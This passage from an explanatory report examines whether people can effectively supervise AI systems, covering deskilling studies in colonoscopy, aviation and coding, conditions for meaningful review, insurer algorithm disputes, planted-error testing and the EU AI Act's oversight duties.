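Such a rule makes sense if senior engineers recognise faults that their colleagues and the tests miss, but it also gives more work to the people with the least time. Suppose a senior engineer reviews all the pull requests of five colleagues and spends 15 minutes on each. This would take about 26 hours a month at the output He and colleagues recorded before the doubling target, and about 55 hours, or roughly a third of a full-time job, at the output they recorded in April 2026. An engineer who can't spare those hours can still sign off every change by reading less of each one.

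## Whether supervisors keep the skill to supervise

Amazon's reported rule depends on senior engineers who can find faults that their colleagues miss. Most of them learned this by writing and repairing code, which agents increasingly do. Working with a machine can weaken supervision in three ways. An expert may lose a skill she no longer uses. She may keep the skill but try less hard because help is usually available. And a beginner who has always worked with the machine may never acquire the skill, which some medical educators call "never-skilling".

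A person who does badly in a single test without the machine may have lost a skill, become less attentive, or never learned the skill. One test can't distinguish these problems, which call for different remedies. An expert who has lost a skill needs practice, while one who has become less attentive may recover as soon as she knows she is on her own. A beginner needs teaching, and the gap in her skill is easy to overlook because she has no earlier performance to compare with.

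### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, is a common measure of skill. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for marking suspicious growths at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off on different days according to a random schedule. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from AI-free days in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors performed all of them. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and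 they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have shown a gain of about three points with AI and missed that both rates were below the starting rate. However, neither that gain nor the drop from the starting rate to 25.3 per cent was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that doctors using AI did worse than they had before it arrived.

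Patients examined after AI arrived were slightly younger than those examined before, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower in the later group. But for more than a third of the patients, they didn't know the reason for the examination and so couldn't adjust for it. Sánchez adds that the season may have contributed to the difference.

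The workload had changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have had a tighter schedule or patients with less to find, though not necessarily longer hours, since they were no longer doing screening examinations. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

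If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is a more likely reason than lost skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially if they still do about half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when software was marking growths, though nobody tracked eye movements in the Polish clinics. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas are too rare for the study to rule out a change.

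### Attempts to repeat the result

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they used detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues analysed 5,013 examinations in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the levels in the table can't be compared between countries, but the changes within each row can.

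| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors lost little or nothing. Their results are compatible with any rate from about 23 per cent (a fall) to about 31 per cent (a rise), so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Part of that gain seems to have lasted, but this lasting part disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. With so few examinations, the trial could also have missed a modest lasting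 effect.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors worked without AI, they still had it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. They suggest that the harm may fade once the software is gone. A temporary effect would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them.

A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, describes a hospital that installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. The doctors who had started with high rates improved, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which gives the number of doctors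 as 53. But the study wasn't randomised, and three more years of experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

The Polish drop is therefore a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors lose skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop, in a comment for Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

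### Airline pilots without their automation

Three months with a new tool can't show what happens over a career. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had spent most of their working lives in highly automated aircraft and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator for about five hours while the researchers switched off one automated system after another. A second pilot carried out instructions but didn't point out mistakes.

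Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the display that tells a pilot how to steer all switched off. The group could still fly this way. During the arrival, they went off course on one of 48 course assignments. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five of 48 cases, compared with one of 48 when the autopilot was flying. Casner and colleagues describe these skills as rusty but mostly intact, which is better than Bainbridge had predicted.

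Other parts of the job went much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. None had practised this recently. They remembered how to tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what came next:

- four didn't set the course for the final approach that was printed on their chart
- seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the approach
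- three descended below the minimum altitude
- six flew the wrong heading after giving up the approach

Only one pilot got through this part of the test without any such error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five then left their assigned altitude. The hardest failure affected every airspeed reading, much as on Air France flight 447. Fifteen pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning.

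About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Those who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots keep their thinking skills in practice by following what the automation is doing, and lose them by letting their minds wander. One would also expect these correlations if some pilots were tired that day or had always been less conscientious.

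Sixteen volunteers are enough to show that very experienced pilots can be bad at tasks they have stopped practising. But the researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing an instrument fault. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots trained to a set standard and were tested again after four months without flying. They still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of position had deteriorated. This supports the idea that thinking skills fade first, though these pilots had stopped flying altogether rather than flying with automation.

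Regulators now require some of this practice. In the United States, pilots can go no more than six months without practising flying on instruments. Since 2019, airline pilots there have also had to practise flying by hand in a simulator, generally every two years. The exercises include departures and arrivals, stall recovery and the loss of reliable airspeed readings. In non-binding guidance from 2022, the FAA also encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

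Practising a known failure may not help much with an unfamiliar one. In the simulator study, pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few familiar faults. If so, more hours of hand-flying would mostly maintain the skill pilots had kept anyway.

### Learning to program with an AI assistant

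The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their jobs before the machine arrived, except for some of the Norwegian trainees. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They knew the programming language Python but not Trio, an add-on for programs that do several things at once. Each had to build two features with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution on request, and the other half coded by hand. All knew a quiz would follow.

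The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which is what a supervisor of coding agents most needs to do. The engineers working by hand had made more mistakes and probably learned from having to fix them. Because some of those with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, the group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

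How people used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. Those who left the coding or the debugging to it averaged less than 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged at least 65 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves were also faster than everyone except the four who delegated everything. These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may learn more in any setting.

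The quiz came minutes after the task, so it is unknown whether the difference would last a month. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, which makes a result that reflects badly on them somewhat more believable. The company expects agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect, but it didn't test this.

### Giving up sooner

The coding experiment measured what people had learned, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people kept trying. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults, one group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and the other without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone, with the option to skip any of them.

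| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect in the first row is inflated because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but in the AI group even someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment removed this bias by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss of performance is therefore better established than the loss of persistence.

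Most adults learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that. The people without AI had just had more practice, while those with AI had become used to instant answers. They also received the same pay whether they tried or not. So the experiment is closer to the Polish doctors' possible lapse of attention than to a beginner's failure to learn. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

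They do cite longer studies of real learners. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. In another experiment, undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework retained less. Together with the coding experiment, these results make it fairly likely that people learn less when a machine supplies the answers. The results don't show that these people remain less skilled after years in a job, where they would also learn from colleagues and their own mistakes.

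### Where future reviewers come from

A senior reviewer has usually done years of junior work, such as drafting memos, reading routine scans or fixing small bugs. Employers value that work for its output, but it also trains junior staff at little extra cost. If a machine does the work more cheaply, the employer saves a salary and junior staff lose the training.

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners in some fields. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since they first reported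 it in August 2025.

The 19 per cent gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed jobs had grown to 110, the gap would put the exposed jobs at about 89. If the less exposed jobs had grown to 125, the exposed jobs would be at about 101, slightly higher than at the start.

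Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared. An alternative explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Companies that want to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most. The timing partly supports this explanation. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other studies found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT only appeared at the end of November that year, and hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around AI by then.

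Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the gap because it was still growing in 2026. The economists also report that the original result held after they controlled for other economic shocks. However, Brookings explains that such studies relate employment to estimates of how exposed an occupation is to AI or how heavily it uses AI, so they can't show why a particular company hired fewer people. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

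Even a large drop in hiring beginners would take years to affect the supply of reviewers. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 beginners a year, and 200 of each year's intake are senior reviewers ten years later. If hiring falls by a fifth, the number of new reviewers will fall to 160 a year, but only after ten years. Until then, the profession has as many experienced people as before and a lower wage bill. A firm that foresees the shortage may still not train anyone, because it can hope to hire people its competitors have trained.

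The shortage may never come. Employers could promote a larger share of the beginners they still hire, or machines might improve enough that the profession needs fewer reviewers. A shortage would also matter less in some of the occupations in the payroll data, such as customer service, where few people spend a decade preparing to check other people's work, than in fields where they do. Counting beginners also doesn't show what they learn, since a firm could hire as many as before and let them spend their days approving output they don't understand.

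### Using AI to teach

The same technology can make training better. In the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 designed to guide students towards the answer prevented part of the harm. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, compared with 65 per cent for those who had asked for answers and 77 per cent for people who had never had AI. The hint-users had chosen their own approach, so this comparison is only suggestive. They also did no better than the people without AI, so the hints avoided a loss but didn't add any learning.

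Better evidence of a benefit comes from a workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support staff whose software suggested replies during chats. When the software broke down, staff who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions. People can read, understand and reuse a good reply to a customer. The Norwegian trainees may have gained so little that lasted because a mark on a colonoscopy image comes with no explanation of how to spot the next polyp.

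Radiology departments could give trainees old scans with known outcomes, ask for a diagnosis before showing the software's answer, and then explain any difference. A trainee could see more rare tumours in a month this way than in several years of ordinary work. But she would produce no reports during those hours, so the hospital would have to pay for training that used to happen as part of the work.

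## Conditions under which supervision catches errors

A well-trained radiologist will still miss the software's mistakes if the hospital gives her ten seconds for each scan. Competence is one of five things a supervisor needs, and the employer largely decides whether she has the other four:

- evidence that doesn't come from the machine
- enough time to examine it
- the competence to judge the machine's output
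- the authority to overrule it
- no penalty for overruling it

Suppose software recommends a date for sending a patient home after a broken hip, and a nurse reviews the date. If the software's data doesn't show that the patient lives alone on the fourth floor, a nurse who sees only that data can't know it either. If she does know but has forty patients to review in a morning, she may not think of it. Even if she notices the problem, she may lack the authority to change the date, or may leave it unchanged because her manager counts every change against her. One missing condition can be enough to let a mistake through. If five such conditions each held in nine cases out of ten, independently of one another, all five would hold in only about 59 per cent of cases.

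People don't always use independent evidence when they have it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a pair of experiments from 2026, physicians decided whether to give patients a fictitious treatment. An AI had wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to it than others. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in the other it worked for neither. The physicians could have discovered the mistake from these results, but they kept trusting the classification.

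A supervisor's own work can also affect the machine's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator, and its help didn't improve the operators' biopsy recommendations. Five patients are too few to generalise from, but the same poor image can cause both the software and the person checking it to make mistakes.

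### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many laws require a person to oversee an algorithm without ensuring that these conditions hold. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green also reviews research on how people use algorithms and concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these rules requires.

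He argues that such rules can do harm by making a bad system easier to adopt. Suppose a court buys software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime, and critics show that its predictions are poor. The court can answer that a judge makes the final decision. If a judge then follows a wrong prediction, the court and the supplier can both blame her, although neither gave her any way to tell which predictions were wrong.

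Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. If an algorithm violates basic rights or can't be trusted, he thinks the agency shouldn't use it, even with human oversight.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that a vague duty could be made testable. A hospital could record the doctor's first opinion, the software's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. Suppose a radiologist at first reads 850 of 1,000 scans correctly. After seeing the software's output, she corrects 60 of her mistakes but changes 25 correct readings to wrong ones, so she finishes with 885 correct, compared with 900 for the software alone.

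Whether the radiologist's supervision has succeeded depends on what it is compared with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The radiologist meets only the second criterion, because she does no worse with the AI than without it but does not beat the AI alone. The comparison with the radiologist alone would matter most to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, and the comparison with the AI alone would matter most to one deciding whether to let the software work unsupervised.

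Testing addresses Green's worry that nobody knows whether oversight works. It doesn't settle whether a court should predict crimes at all, and it has little effect if an agency that fails the test can keep using the system. Green asks for evidence before an agency adopts a system. A trial period could supply it, so he and his opponents may disagree less than it seems.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

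A dispute in American health insurance is about whether human review was more than a formality. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. They decide whether to keep paying for patients to stay in a nursing facility after they leave hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, leaves much of this work to its subsidiary naviHealth. Its program nH Predict compares each patient with past ones and estimates, among other things, how long the patient's stay will last.

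In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers. The table's allegation about staff targets comes from reporting summarised in STAT's *Denied by AI*. Most of the company's answers come from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

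| Question | Allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to stop paying? | nH Predict does, in place of doctors. | Only physicians refuse payment, and they don't rely on nH Predict. | None yet |
| Does the company judge staff by the estimates? | It set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimated days, and staff who didn't comply risked dismissal. | The estimate is only a guide. | None yet |
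| Are the refusals wrong? | About 90% of patients who appeal win. | Staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. | In June 2024, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals to pay for admission when patients appealed. |

If the target existed as reported, the staff had a strong reason not to use their own judgement. UnitedHealth says that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but not refuse it, and that they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians. But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they either extend a stay or refer it for possible refusal. The estimate can therefore influence when a patient's cover comes into question, even if a physician later decides without looking at it. Coordinators may choose other dates, and the company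 points out that Medicare requires regular assessments.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated and paid its coordinators and physicians, and about its internal AI Review Board. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

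The 97 per cent figure comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). If UnitedHealth is right about when it stopped using nH Predict for admissions, the figure concerns naviHealth's reviewers and not the algorithm. It also covers only appealed refusals, so it isn't an error rate for all refusals. Across the 19 insurers that HHS OIG examined, patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed about 17 per cent of all refusals, and nobody re-examined most of the rest. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The lawsuit's 90 per cent is even weaker evidence about the typical refusal, because the complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

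If the first review is careful, it should be rare for nearly every appeal to succeed. Connole (2026) writes in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* that insurers' representatives objected sharply to the inspector general's report.

Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) quotes a Senate report in which UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth took over these reviews in July 2019, when UnitedHealth also began using nH Predict, so the rise could come from the new contractor, the algorithm or both.

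### Review times at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the procedures Cigna covered for it. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to the report.

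Patients sued, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Cigna is still contesting the case. The company says that PxDx is simple software for matching codes and doesn't use AI. It also says that the reviews concern common, inexpensive procedures and take place after treatment. According to Cigna, nobody goes without care because of the reviews, but they may still leave a patient with the bill.

Nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. If the reported times are right, the doctors signed off on the refusals without checking them, and Cigna could have more honestly described the process as automatic. The refusals could still have been correct, since a good matching rule may not need a doctor.

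### Forming a view before seeing the machine's

An employer might make supervisors more independent by asking for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that the researchers described as 96 per cent accurate. Half answered before seeing the AI's classification and could then change their answer. The other half saw the AI's classification first.

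The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps, from 90 per cent on the first ten recordings to 60 per cent, then 50 per cent, and finally zero on the last ten. In that last set, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Forming a view first didn't help. In the last set, participants who had done so scored 52 per cent and the others 65 per cent, though individual scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance.

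Participants' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout the experiment, so some participants must have had the right answer and given it up. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. This is discouraging because the AI was always wrong about a yes-or-no question, so anyone who noticed could have reversed its answers.

Real malfunctions are usually less extreme, and a doctor can normally examine the patient. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although the more experienced ones did no better. Outperforming the AI is also too weak a test on its own, because participants in the last set easily outperformed an AI that was never right but did worse than they had unaided.

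In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave their own first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher overall, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

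The AI seems to have been less independent when it answered after the physicians, who pasted in their own answers along with the case. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. It sometimes copied physicians even though it was instructed to disregard their answers. Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the AI had finished.

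GPT-4 did well on these cases, so a physician who adopted its opinion early usually benefited. In the heart-sound trial, the AI was often wrong, and forming a view first still didn't protect people. An employer therefore can't count on this method to prevent automation bias, but it does provide the record needed to test supervision. Everett and colleagues had the physicians' first answers, so they could tell that seeing the AI's opinion afterwards improved the diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and made them worse in 8 per cent.

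### Planting known errors

Airports have long measured whether their X-ray operators are paying attention. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The operator either presses a button to report it or lets the bag pass, and a message then reveals that the threat was artificial. Over many bags, the airport learns what share of planted threats each operator catches.

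Planted threats also give operators more to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for objects such as tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor of very reliable software is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a target.

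Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without among the normal cases of a hospital's breast-screening service. These were too few to make cancer noticeably more common there. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a test where half contained cancer, they missed only 12 per cent. A hospital that measured its radiologists only in such tests would overestimate how many cancers they catch on an ordinary day.

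An employer could use the same method to estimate the detection rate d in the rule for deciding whether a review is worth its cost. If the employer plants 50 errors and a reviewer catches 35, the estimate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 81 per cent. With 500 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 66 to 74 per cent. The employer could also plant correct outputs to learn how often the reviewer spoils them.

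Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Somebody also has to remove them before they do harm, which is easy with a picture of a gun and harder with a fault in a program that people are already using. Nobody should use the results to punish reviewers for false alarms, since that would again penalize them for overruling the machine.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

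A reviewer with fewer cases has more time for each. Besides triage in the MASAI trial and the fact-checking experiment, there is some evidence on reducing caseloads from CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023. CoDoC learns from past cases at which confidence levels an AI's opinion is more reliable than the doctors', and leaves the remaining cases to the doctors. On past mammograms from a British screening programme, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and it would have cut the doctors' workload by 66 per cent.

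This calculation used old records and assumed that doctors would read the referred mammograms as they had when those were mixed in with all the others. They might do better, because cancer would be more common in the referred group, and the results of Evans and colleagues suggest that they would then miss fewer cancers. Or they might tire sooner if every case were difficult.

When a system refers only its uncertain cases to a person, nobody reviews the errors it makes with high confidence. If the AI in the heart-sound trial had given its answers with high confidence, this method would have passed on none of its mistakes. An organisation that uses the method therefore also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, as lawyers do with discarded documents.

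### Reviewing an AI's interview afterwards

A doctor can also review an AI's work after the AI has questioned the patient. Vedadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, using a version of Google's AMIE. The AI asked about symptoms in a text chat but had instructions not to give the patient individual medical advice. It then wrote a summary with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, which a primary care doctor could edit before approving.

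Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions, and a doctor again reviewed their work. The AI's interviews and summaries received better ratings, and so did the final decisions based on them. Reviewing the AI's work also took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in an earlier study. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably underrates the clinicians, because they don't normally work under such restrictions.

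The reviewing doctor can take as long as she likes and has full authority over the decision, but almost all of her evidence comes from the machine. She can notice that the AI never asked about chest pain, but she can't see that the patient is pale or short of breath. If she could call the patient before approving the plan, she would have some evidence of her own.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

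The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
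- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These duties cover competence and authority well. Time may count as support, but neither article sets a minimum amount of time or forbids employers to penalise people who overrule the system. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since the physicians who followed errors planted in a language model's output had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The Act also doesn't require overseers to catch a minimum share of errors. Green's objection therefore still applies to a company that can show that it trained its overseers but can't show that they catch errors.

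Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that its safety laws already cover. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

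## Who bears responsibility when supervised work goes wrong

Two competent people can separately verify a face match and both be wrong. Suppose they approve a match in which software has confused an innocent woman with someone on camera footage, and the police arrest her. If she asks who is responsible, her question could mean any of five things.

She may be asking who caused the arrest. The software's supplier, the official who bought it and the two people who verified the match all contributed, but someone can cause harm without being at fault. Philosophers usually say that a person deserves blame only if she contributed to the harm and understood enough about the situation to have avoided it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies these two conditions to people who oversee machines. Someone who had only a blurred picture to go on may not have understood enough to deserve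 blame.

The woman may want an explanation, which the police owe her even if nobody deserves blame. She may want the verifiers disciplined. An employer or professional body can punish a verifier for skipping a required comparison, even if the match turns out to be right. Or she may want compensation, which someone who did nothing wrong often has to pay, because in many countries employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Criminal liability is narrower and usually requires proof of fault.

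### What a captain, a doctor and a lawyer answer for

Professionals delegated work long before AI, and each profession has default rules for what happens when it goes wrong.

| Professional | Answers for | Who usually compensates the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | The operation of the aircraft, whoever or whatever is flying it | The airline |
| Doctor | Her own decisions, including whom she delegates to and how she supervises them | The hospital or the doctor's insurer |
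| Lawyer | Everything she signs, and reasonable supervision of her staff | The lawyer, her firm or their insurer |

International rules make the captain responsible for the flight "whether manipulating the controls or not", so the captain remains responsible when the autopilot is on. In return, the captain has the authority to overrule the copilot, disconnect the autopilot or refuse to take off. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline, rather than the captain, pay up to roughly $200,000 for each passenger killed, even if nobody proves it was at fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying if it proves that it wasn't negligent.

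A doctor's duty is more limited. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds them accountable for the decision to delegate, but not for everything a competent colleague then does. American courts once went further under the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which a Pennsylvania court adopted in 1949. It could make a surgeon liable for the negligence of anyone in the operating theatre. Most states have since abandoned or narrowed the doctrine, largely because surgeons don't employ the hospital's nurses and control only part of their work. A doctor whose hospital chose the software, set its thresholds and fixed the time for each scan could similarly argue that they had only partial control.

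Lawyers have the strictest rule about output, and some have been held responsible for signing filings that cited invented cases. Lawyers must also supervise their assistants, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised that this duty extends to AI tools.

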